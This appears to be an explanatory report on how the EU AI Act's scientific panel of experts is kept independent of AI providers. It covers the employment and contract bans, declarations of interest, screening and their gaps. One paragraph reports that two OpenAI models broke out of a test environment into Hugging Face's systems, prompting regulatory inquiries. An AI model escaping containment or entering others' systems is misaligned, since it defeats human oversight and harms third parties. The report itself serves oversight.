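# The independence of the EU AI Act's scientific panel from the AI industry

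## What the scientific panel does and why its independence matters

The scientific panel of independent experts is an advisory body of the European Union. It helps enforce the part of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) that covers general-purpose AI models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. They serve as individuals, and the Act requires each of them to be independent of every AI provider. Yet much of the expertise needed to test the most advanced models is found within those providers, or in organisations that depend on them for money or access.

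### The rules and the office that enforces them

According to the annotated *Article 92* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A provider is anyone who develops such a model or an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. For a system, putting it into service under that name or trademark is enough. A provider can be a company, a public authority or an individual, and the product can be free or for sale.

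All providers of general-purpose models have some duties under the Act, but heavier ones apply to models with "systemic risk". This is risk that stems from a model's high-impact capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

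The AI Office supervises all this. It is part of the Commission, not a separate agency, and the Act's references to the Office legally mean the Commission. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In the meantime, the Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that these talks are still its first tool of choice.

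The Office needs outside help partly because it is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit with the new powers has 36 people. The panel has more members than that, although they have other jobs. The Office's workload is also growing. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", gave the Office sole charge of most AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The same law entitles the Office to "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure.

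In November 2026, The Future Society and other civil society groups argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. That takes people who know how such results are produced and where they can mislead.

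### The panel's tasks

Article 68 of the Act is the panel's legal basis, and the Digital Omnibus left it untouched. The tasks, as listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, come down to these:

- The panel alerts the AI Office to possible systemic risks from general-purpose models. The formal version of this warning is the "qualified alert".
- It advises on how to classify models, including whether a given model belongs in the systemic-risk class.
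- It contributes to tools, templates and methods for evaluating what models can do, including benchmarks (standard tests that allow comparison between models).
- It supports national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products in each member state, when they ask for help, and it assists with cases that cross borders. It also supports the AI Office in the "Union safeguard procedure", in which the Commission steps in when national regulators disagree about action against an AI system.

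In all of these, the panel advises and the Commission decides, even when the panel uses its strongest instrument, the qualified alert. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert where it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel must approve it. The panel must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts.

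The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the panel's detailed working rules, gives the AI Office two weeks to process a complete alert. The Office either launches measures or closes the alert, and the regulation never requires it to launch measures. If it does launch them, a rapporteur (the panel member who leads a task) and two contributors advise the Commission on what to adopt. National regulators also request the panel's help through the Office, which can refuse requests it considers unnecessary or disproportionate.

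The panel can still harm a provider's interests, because a small enforcement unit will often have little basis for overruling 60 specialists on a technical point. The panel's secretariat, run by the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, must also publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where publication would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. If the AI Office ignored clear advice, it might therefore have to do so publicly.

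### From the Act to the first appointments

Setting up the panel took 22 months from the day the Act became law:

- On 1 August 2024 the AI Act entered into force.
- On 7 March 2025 the Commission adopted the implementing regulation, which caps the panel at 60 experts.
- On 16 June 2025 the Commission opened a call for applications, which the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) announced, and it closed the call on 14 September.
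- On 1 June 2026 the Commission named the members, in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

Providers of general-purpose models had duties for ten months before the panel had any members. The members were appointed two months before the enforcement powers took effect.

### What a provider can gain or lose

The panel's advice affects providers most directly when it concerns classification. If the panel advises that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class and the Commission agrees, the provider takes on the extra duties, which it may avoid if the panel advises the opposite. Advice on methods is less visible but affects more models, because a benchmark that misses a dangerous capability would make every model with that capability look safer than it is.

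An alert can lead to more intrusive steps. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model, and under *Article 92* it may request access through an API (an interface through which software can query the model) or by other technical means, including source code. Under *Article 93*, it may then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

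Under *Article 101*, the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must hear the provider before imposing a fine, and the Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase it.

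By late November 2026 the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Stan reported. The AI Office's requests covered every containment breach, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had since changed. A company that answers such a request with incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

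Whoever helps choose the questions in an inquiry can make it easier or harder for the company that has to answer them. An expert with a stake in OpenAI has a reason to choose easier questions for it, and an expert with a stake in one of its rivals has a reason to choose harder ones.

Access to confidential information is a separate concern. A rapporteur who needs a provider's internal documents can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them, if a third of the panel agrees. If the Office consents, only the rapporteur and the contributors on that task can see the material, for a limited time. The rapporteur must first declare that the information will be used only for the stated purpose and describe how it will be kept confidential. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

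Panel members may see more if the Commission appoints them to evaluate a model on its behalf, since access for an evaluation can extend to source code. All members have a duty of professional secrecy, but what a rapporteur learns about one developer's safeguards or training could be very valuable to another. A rapporteur with a hidden tie to a competitor could therefore do damage by leaking that information, even if their advice were fair.

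### The Advisory Forum, where industry has seats

The panel is easy to confuse with the Advisory Forum, which the European Commission appointed on the same day under Article 67 of the Act. The Forum gives general advice on the whole Act, including technical standards and problems of implementation. The Commission chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications, across civil society, academia and industry. Five bodies also sit on the Forum permanently: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), its cybersecurity agency and three European standards organisations (FRA, 2026).

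Commercial interests are formally represented in the Forum. In November 2026 its members elected two co-chairs, and the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* describes one as representing non-commercial views and the other commercial ones. The commercial co-chair is a senior executive at Starkdata, a Portuguese company with an AI-powered analytics platform, and that job would very probably disqualify her from the scientific panel. Non-profits are a minority, with 36 registered organisations among the 174, according to the ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*.

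The Forum's members represent interests, while the panel is meant to consist of people without such interests. AI companies can therefore still advise the Commission through the Forum even if the panel has a strict independence rule. Such a rule does keep their staff away from qualified alerts and other companies' confidential files, where a commercial interest could do the most harm but inside knowledge would also help most.

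### Skill and distance

Working with a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) may give people the skill the panel needs but also make them less independent of the industry. In its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), the European Commission asked for expertise in areas such as adversarial testing, deceptive behaviour in models and preventing the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Developers face these problems daily on systems that outsiders often cannot inspect. An academic can learn a lot from published work and openly available models, but may not know how a company's internal tests run or what they tend to miss. Someone who has run those tests does know, but may also have friends at the company, own shares in it or hope to return. The AI Office has met the same difficulty with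 the outside evaluators who test models for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the Office held on how qualified and how independent these evaluators need to be.

### Three meanings of independence

How bad this dilemma is depends on what "independence" means, and the word covers at least three things.

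Independence can mean that an expert has no legal tie to a provider, either through a job or a contract. This is fairly easy to check, and the implementing regulation requires it for as long as an expert serves.

Independence can also mean that an expert does not depend on a provider financially. A professor may have no contract with any AI company, but her laboratory may depend on a company's grant, or much of her savings may be in its shares. The Commission's call asks candidates to declare research support and investments, but the implementing regulation does not ban either outright.

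Independence can also mean that an expert is unbiased, and would weigh the same evidence the same way whichever company had built the model. Article 68 requires this as well. Experts must act with "impartiality and objectivity" and may not take instructions from anyone.

An expert's legal and financial ties to a company are an imperfect guide to how fairly she will judge it. A researcher who left a developer years ago and sold her shares has no such ties, but may still see safety problems much as her old colleagues do. A long-standing campaigner against the same company has none either, but the company could reasonably doubt that he would give it a fair hearing. An engineer with a small consulting contract might be fairer than both of them, despite her legal tie.

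Nobody can inspect an expert's judgement directly, so the Commission has to rely on outward signs such as jobs and money. Its definition of a conflict of interest includes any interest that may compromise an expert's capacity to act independently and in the public interest, or that others may reasonably perceive as doing so. An expert can therefore have a conflict of interest without ever having given a biased opinion.

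## The rule against working for an AI provider

The only ties to an AI company that the EU rules explicitly ban for experts are a job and a contract. The implementing regulation and the call for applications both contain this ban, but their wording differs in ways that affect who can join the panel.

### Four texts side by side

The requirement comes from Article 68(2)(b) of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. The European Commission explained it in more detail in recital 8 and Article 10(2) of the implementing regulation, and restated it for applicants in its 2025 call.

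| Text | Legal status | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 68(2)(b) of the Act | Binding | Experts must show that they are independent of every provider, whether it makes AI systems or general-purpose models | No period given |
| Recital 8 of the regulation | Explanatory | Experts should be independent from any provider, so as to avoid conflicts of interest | During their tasks |
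| Article 10(2) of the regulation | Binding, but ranks below the Act | No job or contractual relationship with a provider, "which could affect" independence, impartiality and objectivity | Throughout the term |
| 2025 call | Selection criteria | No job or contractual relationship with a provider | On applying and throughout the term |

Article 68 requires experts to prove their independence but does not define it. Article 10(2) partly defines it. The test in the call is stricter because it omits the words "which could affect" and starts earlier.

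Article 3 of the regulation leaves the selection criteria to the call, so the Commission was entitled to make them stricter. But those criteria only govern appointment to the panel. The regulation's rules on dismissal and the commitment that members sign both refer to Article 10. If a member signed a harmless contract with a provider halfway through her term, she would break the call's wording but arguably not Article 10(2), so the Commission would have a weak case for removing her. Even a clear breach does not end a membership automatically, because the AI Office "may" take appropriate measures, including dismissal.

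### Who counts as a provider

The panel works mainly on general-purpose models, but the ban covers providers of any AI system. SpringLex's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity*, an annotated copy of the regulation, includes the Act's definition of an AI system, which is broadly a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. A company that sells software for sorting job applications is therefore a provider, and so is a bank that commissions a credit-scoring tool and puts it into service under its own name. A company that only uses AI systems sold under other firms' names is not a provider.

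An employee of the recruitment-software company is therefore ineligible, just as an employee of OpenAI is. There is some reason for this, because the panel also helps national regulators with their work on AI systems, and a regulator might ask for help with that company's product.

The ban probably covers work for any AI provider. Article 3(3)(b) of the regulation requires independence from any provider of "the AI system", which could mean only the provider under examination, but the word "the" is probably a drafting slip. The same clause refers back to Article 68(2)(b), which covers every provider, and the Commission chooses members before anyone knows which models they will examine.

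### What counts as a contract

Neither the regulation nor the call defines "contractual relationship", sets a minimum value for one, or limits the ban to paid work. A consulting agreement clearly counts. On a literal reading, so do a non-disclosure agreement, a software licence and the terms people accept when they open a chatbot account.

The ban applies to an expert only if she herself has a contract with a developer. If only her employer has one, she is not covered, even if the developer's money pays her salary.

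The ban also does not mention ownership. A founder who has left her AI start-up's payroll but still owns half the company is not an employee, and owning shares is not obviously a contract with the company, but few people would call her independent of it. Under Article 68, jobs and contracts always disqualify an expert. Whether the rules exclude the founder depends on whether other ties can too.

The stronger argument seems to be that independence requires more than having no job or contract with an AI provider. Article 10(2) of the implementing regulation obliges experts to be independent, "requiring that" they have no such job or contract, but this wording leaves room for other conditions. An implementing regulation also cannot reduce what the Act itself demands. There is still a decent argument that these are the only conditions. The Commission's first draft banned financial interests as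 well, and the final text does not, so it would be strange if Article 68 of the Act banned them anyway.

The Commission's rules for outside evaluators also suggest that independence means more than having no current job or contract with a provider. These rules are in a separate regulation on model evaluations and fines, which the Commission drafted in 2026. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, asked for significant improvements to the draft in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). Article 3 of the rules, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers the experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. To judge their independence under the same Article 68(2)(b), the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months.

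### What "which could affect" does

The grammar of Article 10(2) leaves unclear what its final clause, about effects on independence, refers to. The clause might limit only the ban on contracts, so that experts could not hold any job with a provider but could hold contracts that would not affect their independence. It might also limit the ban on jobs, which would help a lecturer whose university has released a small AI tool. Or it might limit neither ban, since the comma before "which" allows the clause to be read as explaining that jobs and contracts are banned because they could affect independence.

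That last reading would match the call, but it would make the ban unworkable, because Google, Microsoft and Apple are all providers and almost everyone has accepted terms of use from at least one of them. The phrase most likely exempts at least harmless contracts. It is less clear whether it also exempts some jobs. A court would compare the regulation's 24 language versions, which are equally authentic, and some may be clearer than the English.

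Any exemption is narrow. The phrase "could affect" requires only a possibility, so the AI Office does not have to show that a contract actually influenced the expert. A well-paid consultancy therefore fails the test as soon as the expert signs the contract.

The call has no such phrase, though the AI Office cannot have applied the call literally, since it found 60 people to appoint. The omission probably mattered most to the candidates. Under Article 10(2), a candidate with a minor contract could argue that it was harmless. No wording in the call supported that argument, so the safe course was to end the contract before applying.

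### No cooling-off period

Article 10(2) applies "throughout the term of office", so it does not cover work before or after the term. Under the regulation, a researcher could join the panel days after leaving an AI developer.

The call makes this harder by also requiring candidates to be free of such ties when they applied. A developer's employee who wanted a seat on the first panel therefore had to resign by the application deadline in September 2025, eight and a half months before the panel existed, without knowing whether she would be appointed. The seat would not have replaced her salary either, because the regulation provides for payment only when a member serves as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. Few people would give up a job at a frontier developer on those terms, so the call may have kept out current staff who would have been willing to leave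 once appointed.

Read literally, though, the call's ban applies on the day of application and during the term, but not in the months in between. A candidate with no ties in September could have worked for a developer from October to May without breaking it. She would have had to update her declaration of interests before her appointment, so the AI Office would have known about the work.

A member can join a developer the day after leaving the panel. The ban applies if she signs the employment contract while she is still a member, even if the job starts later, because she is then in a contractual relationship during her term. An informal promise of a job is not a contract, but members have to report upcoming activities on the declaration form. Former members who join a developer still know what they learned about its competitors, but the duty of professional secrecy continues after they leave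 the panel and forbids them to disclose it.

Other EU bodies are stricter. The EU's food safety agency has two-year waiting periods for a wide range of professional interests that overlap with an expert's work for the agency (EFSA, 2024). The same wait would probably harm the AI panel more, because knowledge of how a developer tests its models goes out of date quickly. A shorter wait is possible, like the 12-month look-back for outside evaluators, but the panel's rules contain no waiting period.

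### How the ban became narrower

The European Commission first proposed a much broader rule. It published its *Draft implementing regulation* (2024) on 18 October 2024 and took public comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. The *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), by the human rights organisation Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), quotes the key passages. Article 10(2) of the draft barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and Article 3(3) made "absence of conflict of interest" a selection criterion.

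Neither passage is in the regulation the Commission adopted in March 2025. Article 10(2) now covers jobs and contracts instead of interests in general. Article 3(3) still lists independence from providers, impartiality and objectivity, but no longer the absence of conflicts of interest. A former employee with shares in a developer, whom the draft would have barred, can now join the panel if she declares the shares and the Commission does not find a conflict serious enough to exclude her.

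LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), a legal-news summary, also describes the change as a narrowing. It overstates this by limiting the final rule to providers of general-purpose models, when the text also covers providers of AI systems. But it usefully points out that the final text does not expressly treat work for copyright holders or think tanks as compromising. An expert who advises publishers on their claims against AI developers has an obvious stake in how the panel treats those developers. The draft's criterion could have excluded this expert, but the final ban does not, so the expert would have to disclose any such conflict in the declaration.

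The regulation's recitals give no reason for the change. The draft may have been too broad to apply. "Other interests" has no clear limit, and anyone whose pension fund holds Microsoft shares has a financial interest in a provider. The Commission could have dealt with the pension problem by setting a minimum value for shareholdings, but it removed financial interests from the ban.

It is also unclear who wanted the change. ICCL was asking for stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, suggested edits to eight articles in its *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024), but none to Article 10(2). Member states had to approve the regulation and used that power to press for national quotas, according to Zenner's *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). Zenner,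 who advises a member of the European Parliament and worked on the Act's negotiations, does not mention any pressure over conflicts of interest.

### What ICCL asked for

ICCL had praised the draft for its emphasis on avoiding conflicts of interest, which it had called for two months earlier in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). In November it asked the Commission to go further and state in Article 10(3) that an expert is ineligible if the declaration of interests reveals a conflict. The Commission did not add this, and under the 2025 call it can appoint an expert who has a conflict and exclude them from particular tasks, discussions or votes.

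ICCL had also noticed a contradiction in the draft. Under Recital 6, the panel's chair and secretariat were to take "possible conflicts of interests" into account when choosing who would work on a task. ICCL argued that the recital should change, because if the Commission selected only people without conflicts, there would be none to take into account. The Commission instead kept the recital and dropped the absence of conflicts from the selection criteria.

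ICCL's argument had a gap, because a member with no conflicts of interest when appointed can acquire one later, for example if she inherits shares in an AI developer or her husband takes a job at one. Even a panel with strict selection needs a way to handle such conflicts. This is a reason to keep recital 6, but it does not explain why the selection criterion had to be removed.

The other requests concerned the panel's dealings with the AI Office and were only slightly more successful. ICCL wanted a time limit for the Office to process requests from the panel, and the final regulation sets a two-week limit for alerts. It wanted the Commission to publish the Office's decisions on the panel's requests, with reasons, but Article 12's list of documents to publish does not include them. It also wanted to delete the references to trade secrets from the rules on access to information, arguing that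 members are already bound to secrecy, but Recital 12 still contains one.

### Seven hypothetical experts

The answers below are an interpretation of the rule's wording, not the Commission's official position. They concern only the ban on jobs and contracts. An expert whom the ban does not exclude may still have a conflict of interest that keeps her off the panel or away from certain tasks.

| Expert | Article 10(2) | 2025 call |
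|---|---|---|
| Current employee of a developer | Clearly barred | Clearly barred |
| Former employee who keeps shares | Clearly allowed if no contract remains | The same, if she left before applying |
| Freelance red-teamer paid by a developer | Clearly barred | Clearly barred |
| Salaried researcher at an evaluator that contracts with developers | Clearly allowed if she has no agreement of her own with a provider | The same |
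| Professor with a company grant | Uncertain: depends on who signed | Uncertain: depends on who signed |
| Academic whose university places an AI system on the market | Uncertain | Barred if read literally |
| User of free model access under a developer's terms | Ordinary access clearly allowed, special access uncertain | Barred if read literally |

A current employee of an AI provider could not avoid the ban by taking unpaid leave, because her employment contract would still be in force. A professor who works one day a week on a developer's payroll is also an employee.

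The ban does not apply to the former employee if she owns ordinary shares outright and has no other agreement with the company, however much the shares are worth. But she may also have unvested stock options, or a severance agreement that forbids her to criticise the company. Either is a contract with a provider, and either could affect her independence, since she could lose money by offending her old employer.

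If a developer pays a freelance red-teamer to attack its model and find weaknesses, that contract clearly could affect his independence. A framework agreement would also count as such a contract, even in months when he has no work under it. He could join the panel if he ended the arrangement before applying.

If a developer pays the freelancer €50,000 to test its new model, he cannot serve on the panel. The salaried researcher can serve even if she does the same test, provided the developer hires the evaluation company that employs her. Her salary may depend less on any one client than his fee does, but the difference is slight if the company has only two or three clients. She could still be excluded if the developer has her sign a non-disclosure agreement in her own name, which would give her a contract with a provider, or if her employer releases an AI tool under its own brand, which would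 make it a provider and her a provider's employee.

Zenner argues that the panel needs independent third-party evaluators, and that research grants and red-teaming contracts "need not be a problem" if enough other members have no such ties. The rules allow staff at evaluation companies to serve, but bar anyone who personally holds a paid red-teaming contract during the term.

Whether the ban covers the professor's grant depends on who signed for it. Often the university is the party to the agreement, so the professor has no contract with the company, even if the money pays for her whole laboratory. If the company awarded her a personal fellowship, she probably has one. Some agreements fall in between, because the university is the formal recipient but the professor also signs to accept certain conditions. The amount makes no difference to the ban, whereas EFSA limits private funding to 25%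 of an expert's research budget in areas related to the agency's work.

The most awkward case is an academic whose university places an AI system on the market, because many people could be in that position. Most of the panel's members work in academia, according to the European Commission. Research alone does not make a university a provider. Under Article 2(8), in the copy kept by ETO AGORA, the Act does not cover research and development on a system that has yet to go on the market or into service. But a university that releases a translation tool or a language model under its own name probably is a provider, even if the system is free. All its staff then work for a provider, including those who have nothing to do with the system. The call's wording excludes them. Article 10(2) does too, unless "which could affect" applies to jobs as well as contracts. The EU's Court of Justice faced a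 comparable question about experts employed by university hospitals in *Pharma Mar*, a medicines case.

Free access to a model usually comes with terms of use, and accepting them normally creates a contract. The call's wording would therefore exclude anyone with a free ChatGPT account. The Commission cannot have intended this, because panel members need to use the models they advise on. Article 10(2) avoids this result if the qualifier exempts harmless contracts. But a developer might also give a researcher special access, such as early use of an unreleased model or free computing credits worth thousands of euros, and keep the right to withdraw it at any time. If her research depends on that access, she has a reason not to annoy the developer, and Article 10(2) may well bar her even though she has never received any money.

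## Declaring interests and screening candidates

The ban on jobs and contracts with AI providers does not cover shares, research grants or past jobs, and the AI Office learns about these mainly from a form. Article 68(4) of the Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires each expert to declare their interests publicly and the AI Office to have procedures "to actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest".

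To join the panel, candidates had to complete the declaration of interests form in Annex I of the European Commission's 2025 call. The Commission took the form's questions, definitions and thresholds almost word for word from its *Standard declaration of interests (DOI) form*, which is for scientific working groups on public health, consumer safety and the environment, not AI. This may be why the panel's form mentions rents but not share options.

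### The eight questions

| Question | What the candidate must declare | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment, consultancy and legal representation | Jobs, consultancy (including advisory work), unpaid posts and legal representation | Past five years |
| 2. Managing and scientific advisory bodies | Taking part in an organisation's internal decisions, or in a scientific advisory body with a vote on its outputs | Past five years |
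| 3. Research support | Grants, rents, sponsorships, fellowships and non-monetary support, to the candidate or her research institution | Past five years |
| 4. Financial interests | Investments of more than €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5% of its votes | Current |
| 5. Intellectual property | Patents, trademarks, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect | Current |
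| 6. Public statements and positions | Expert opinions or testimony for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or judicial process; posts in which she represented interests or defended an opinion | Past five years for opinions and testimony; no period given for posts |
| 7. Family | Interests of close family members that could be seen as undermining her independence | No period given |
| 8. Other information | Anything else that could be seen as undermining her independence | No period given |

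The first four questions concern organisations "with an interest in the field of activity of the scientific panel". The form does not define that phrase, but it clearly covers more than AI providers. For example, a publisher suing a developer and a charity campaigning for tighter regulation both have an interest in the field.

For each job or grant, the candidate gives the organisation's name, the dates and a description, but the form has no space for the amount, so a €500 lecture fee and a €200,000 consultancy can look much the same. The European Commission (2016) said in its *Framework for Commission expert groups* that it should publish only what is needed to ensure experts' independence, and gave pay levels as an example of what to leave out. Leaving them out protects privacy, but the size of a payment is often the best clue to how much an expert could lose by upsetting the payer.

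The question on research support is unusually broad. It covers non-monetary support, which includes free computing credits and special access to models, as well as money that went to the candidate's institution but never reached her. But "research entity" could mean her laboratory or her whole university, and a professor at a large university may not know which companies fund other departments.

The question on investments is much narrower. It doesn't cover shares that the candidate sold the day before she signed. The €10,000 minimum also applies to each company separately, so someone with €9,000 in each of five AI developers has €45,000 in the industry and nothing to declare under this question. Candidates must also declare a holding below the minimum if it carries 5% of the votes. This covers founders of very small companies, since a 5% stake in a start-up worth €100,000 is worth only €5,000.

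Candidates should declare their intellectual property, whatever its value. A patent on a way of watermarking AI-generated images is relevant, for example, because the panel might recommend that method or a competing one.

The question on public statements applies to the industry's critics as well as its supporters. Someone who testified to a parliament on behalf of a digital rights group has to declare it, as does a developer's expert witness. Testimony someone gave purely in their own name does not have to be declared, unless they held a post in which they defended the same opinion.

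### What the definitions leave out

The form distinguishes a "legal entity" from a "body". A legal entity is a company, trade association, consultancy, research institute or similar enterprise with funding "significantly derived from commercial sources". The term includes the candidate's own business or law office. A body is a governmental, international or non-profit organisation.

The distinction causes a problem in the first question. Read literally, the question covers employment by a "natural or legal entity" but unpaid posts in a legal entity "or other body". A candidate would have to declare an unpaid seat on a charity's board but not a salaried job at the same charity. The Commission is very unlikely to have meant this, and the answer box asks for the "name of entity or body". But the question's wording would support a candidate who left out a job at a non-profit.

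The form does not set a percentage for "significantly", so it is unclear whether some organisations are legal entities, bodies or both. For example, a non-profit that tests AI models might get 30% of its income from developers and the rest from grants.

"Close family member" means a spouse or registered partner, a child or a parent. Children include the spouse's or registered partner's children from other relationships. The definition leaves out siblings, grandparents and in-laws. It also leaves out an unregistered partner, even one who has lived with the expert for 20 years, and that partner's children from other relationships.

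The last question partly fills these gaps, because it covers any other element that could be seen as undermining independence. The European Commission's implementing regulation also sets no minimum value, and Article 10(3) requires experts to declare "any interest" that could amount to a conflict. A conscientious candidate would therefore mention her long-term partner's job at a developer, or a large holding spread across several AI companies, but a less conscientious one could decide that neither was relevant, and little in the form would prompt her to reconsider.

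### How the AI Office screens a declaration

Candidates submitted the form with a CV and a statement of motivation. According to the call's privacy notice, the AI Office analyses the applications and also checks public information, such as publications, for potential conflicts. Under Annex II, a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict of interest, and answering "yes" does not automatically disqualify anyone. The screening can end in three ways:

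- The officials find no conflict, and the candidate is eligible for appointment without restrictions.
- They find a conflict and reject the candidate, who is told the outcome of the assessment.
- They find a conflict but appoint the candidate with restrictions. She may have to stay out of certain meetings, drafting work, discussions or votes.

Annex II leaves it to the "specific circumstances" whether a conflict should lead to rejection or whether restrictions are enough. The European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) are more detailed. Officials from the unit that manages a group weigh the nature, type and size of the interest and how far it can reasonably be expected to influence the expert's advice. They may ask the candidate for more information, which could include the amounts missing from the form. A head of unit or someone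 more senior decides, and the Commission must record the conflict and how it dealt with it.

These rules also cover bodies similar to expert groups, so they probably apply to the panel, but the call does not cite them. The European Commission's *Guidance for filling in the declaration of interests (DOI) form*, which is the standard version of Annex II, provides for a review "in accordance with the horizontal rules". Annex II repeats the sentence without those words. If the Commission dropped the reference to the rules on purpose, the officials who screened the panel may have had no written criteria to follow.

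Annex II also omits the standard guidance's option of appointing someone with a conflict of interest to openly represent a shared interest. Such an appointment would make no sense on a panel of independent experts, but the Advisory Forum has seats for such representatives. ICCL suggested in 2024 that the Commission consider experts with conflicts for the Forum if it could not find enough independent ones.

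A case about dental fillings shows how restrictions can work. A citizen complained that members of a Commission working group on the safety of dental amalgam were too close to the dental industry. The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions, and its *Decision in case 1832/2014/TN* records that one member had an interest related to the chemical bisphenol A. That member stayed in the group but did not contribute to the parts of its draft opinion about the chemical. The Ombudsman considered this appropriate.

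Restrictions are harder to design when an interest relates to most of a panel's work. If a member owns shares in one AI developer, the AI Office can exclude her from tasks about that company. But the shares may also gain value if the panel recommends stricter duties for a rival, or a benchmark on which the company's models do well.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer, Eva, left a frontier developer in the summer of 2019 and applied to the panel in August 2025. She still owns €60,000 of the developer's shares and has options to buy more. She now works for a non-profit evaluator that depends on grants from a charitable foundation and has free access to several developers' models. The foundation has invested part of its money in Eva's old employer. Eva's brother works for a rival developer.

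| Fact | Does Eva have to declare it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Her old job | No | She left more than five years ago |
| Her shares | Yes, under question 4 | They are worth more than €10,000 |
| Her share options | Unclear | Question 4 does not mention options |
| Her current job | Probably, under question 1 | The literal wording may not cover salaried work for a non-profit |
| The foundation's grants | Yes, under question 3, if the foundation has an interest in AI | They support the research entity she belongs to |
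| The evaluator's free access to models | Yes, under question 3 | It is non-monetary support |
| The foundation's stake in the developer | Only if she thinks it belongs under question 8 | No question covers a funder's investments |
| Her brother's job | Only if she thinks it belongs under question 8 | Brothers are not close family members |

The AI Office would probably find out about the old job anyway, because Eva has to send a CV, though the public might not. The regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish members' CVs, but the European Commission's page on the panel describes a single PDF with the members' biographies and declarations, and a short biography can easily leave out a job that ended in 2019.

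Eva has four ties to the developer: her old job, her shares, her options and the foundation's stake. Her declaration would therefore clearly show only the shares. It might not reveal that she had worked there, and it would name the foundation without showing that it had money in the same company.

The shares would very probably count as a conflict of interest, at least for tasks about her old employer. The AI Office could reject her, or appoint her and keep her away from those tasks. If she sold the shares before applying, question 4 would no longer apply and she would have much less to declare. Her stock options might still exclude her under the ban on contracts.

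### Updates and dismissal

Experts must update their declarations before they join the panel or its reserve list and whenever their circumstances change, but the regulation does not require a new declaration every year. The European Ombudsman had suggested yearly updates for all of the Commission's independent experts, but noted when closing an inquiry into expert groups in 2017 that the Commission had not made them compulsory. Under the horizontal rules, the chair of each group instead reminds members at the first meeting of the year to report any changes. This reminder is useful, but it will not help much if a member has not noticed a change. For example, someone who owned €8,000 of shares in a developer when she applied might not realise that they are now worth €12,000.

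Failing to declare an interest breaches the regulation even if the interest turns out to be harmless. The AI Office can dismiss a member for it, and the Commission can then appoint someone from the reserve list, but the regulation provides for no fine. Candidates declare only that the form is true and complete "to the best of my knowledge", which makes it hard to punish an honest mistake.

### What the public can see

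In its 2016 framework, the European Commission argued for publishing experts' declarations because outsiders need to be able to examine their interests to trust the advice, and because publication encourages integrity. Having all 60 declarations in one PDF should make them easier to compare.

But the Commission also promises technical measures that signal to search engines not to list the forms. Someone who searches for a member's name and "shares" is therefore unlikely to find her declaration unless she already knows about the panel's page. The privacy argument for this is reasonable, because the forms can include details about spouses, parents and children who did not apply to join the panel. But the measure also hides the experts' own shareholdings from casual searches. Publishing the family details separately would have protected relatives while keeping the experts' own interests easy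 to find.

Experts' declaration forms stay online only while they are members, and the AI Office keeps applicants' data only for the panel's term. If a former member takes a job at an AI developer in 2029, a journalist may find no official record of what the member declared in 2026.

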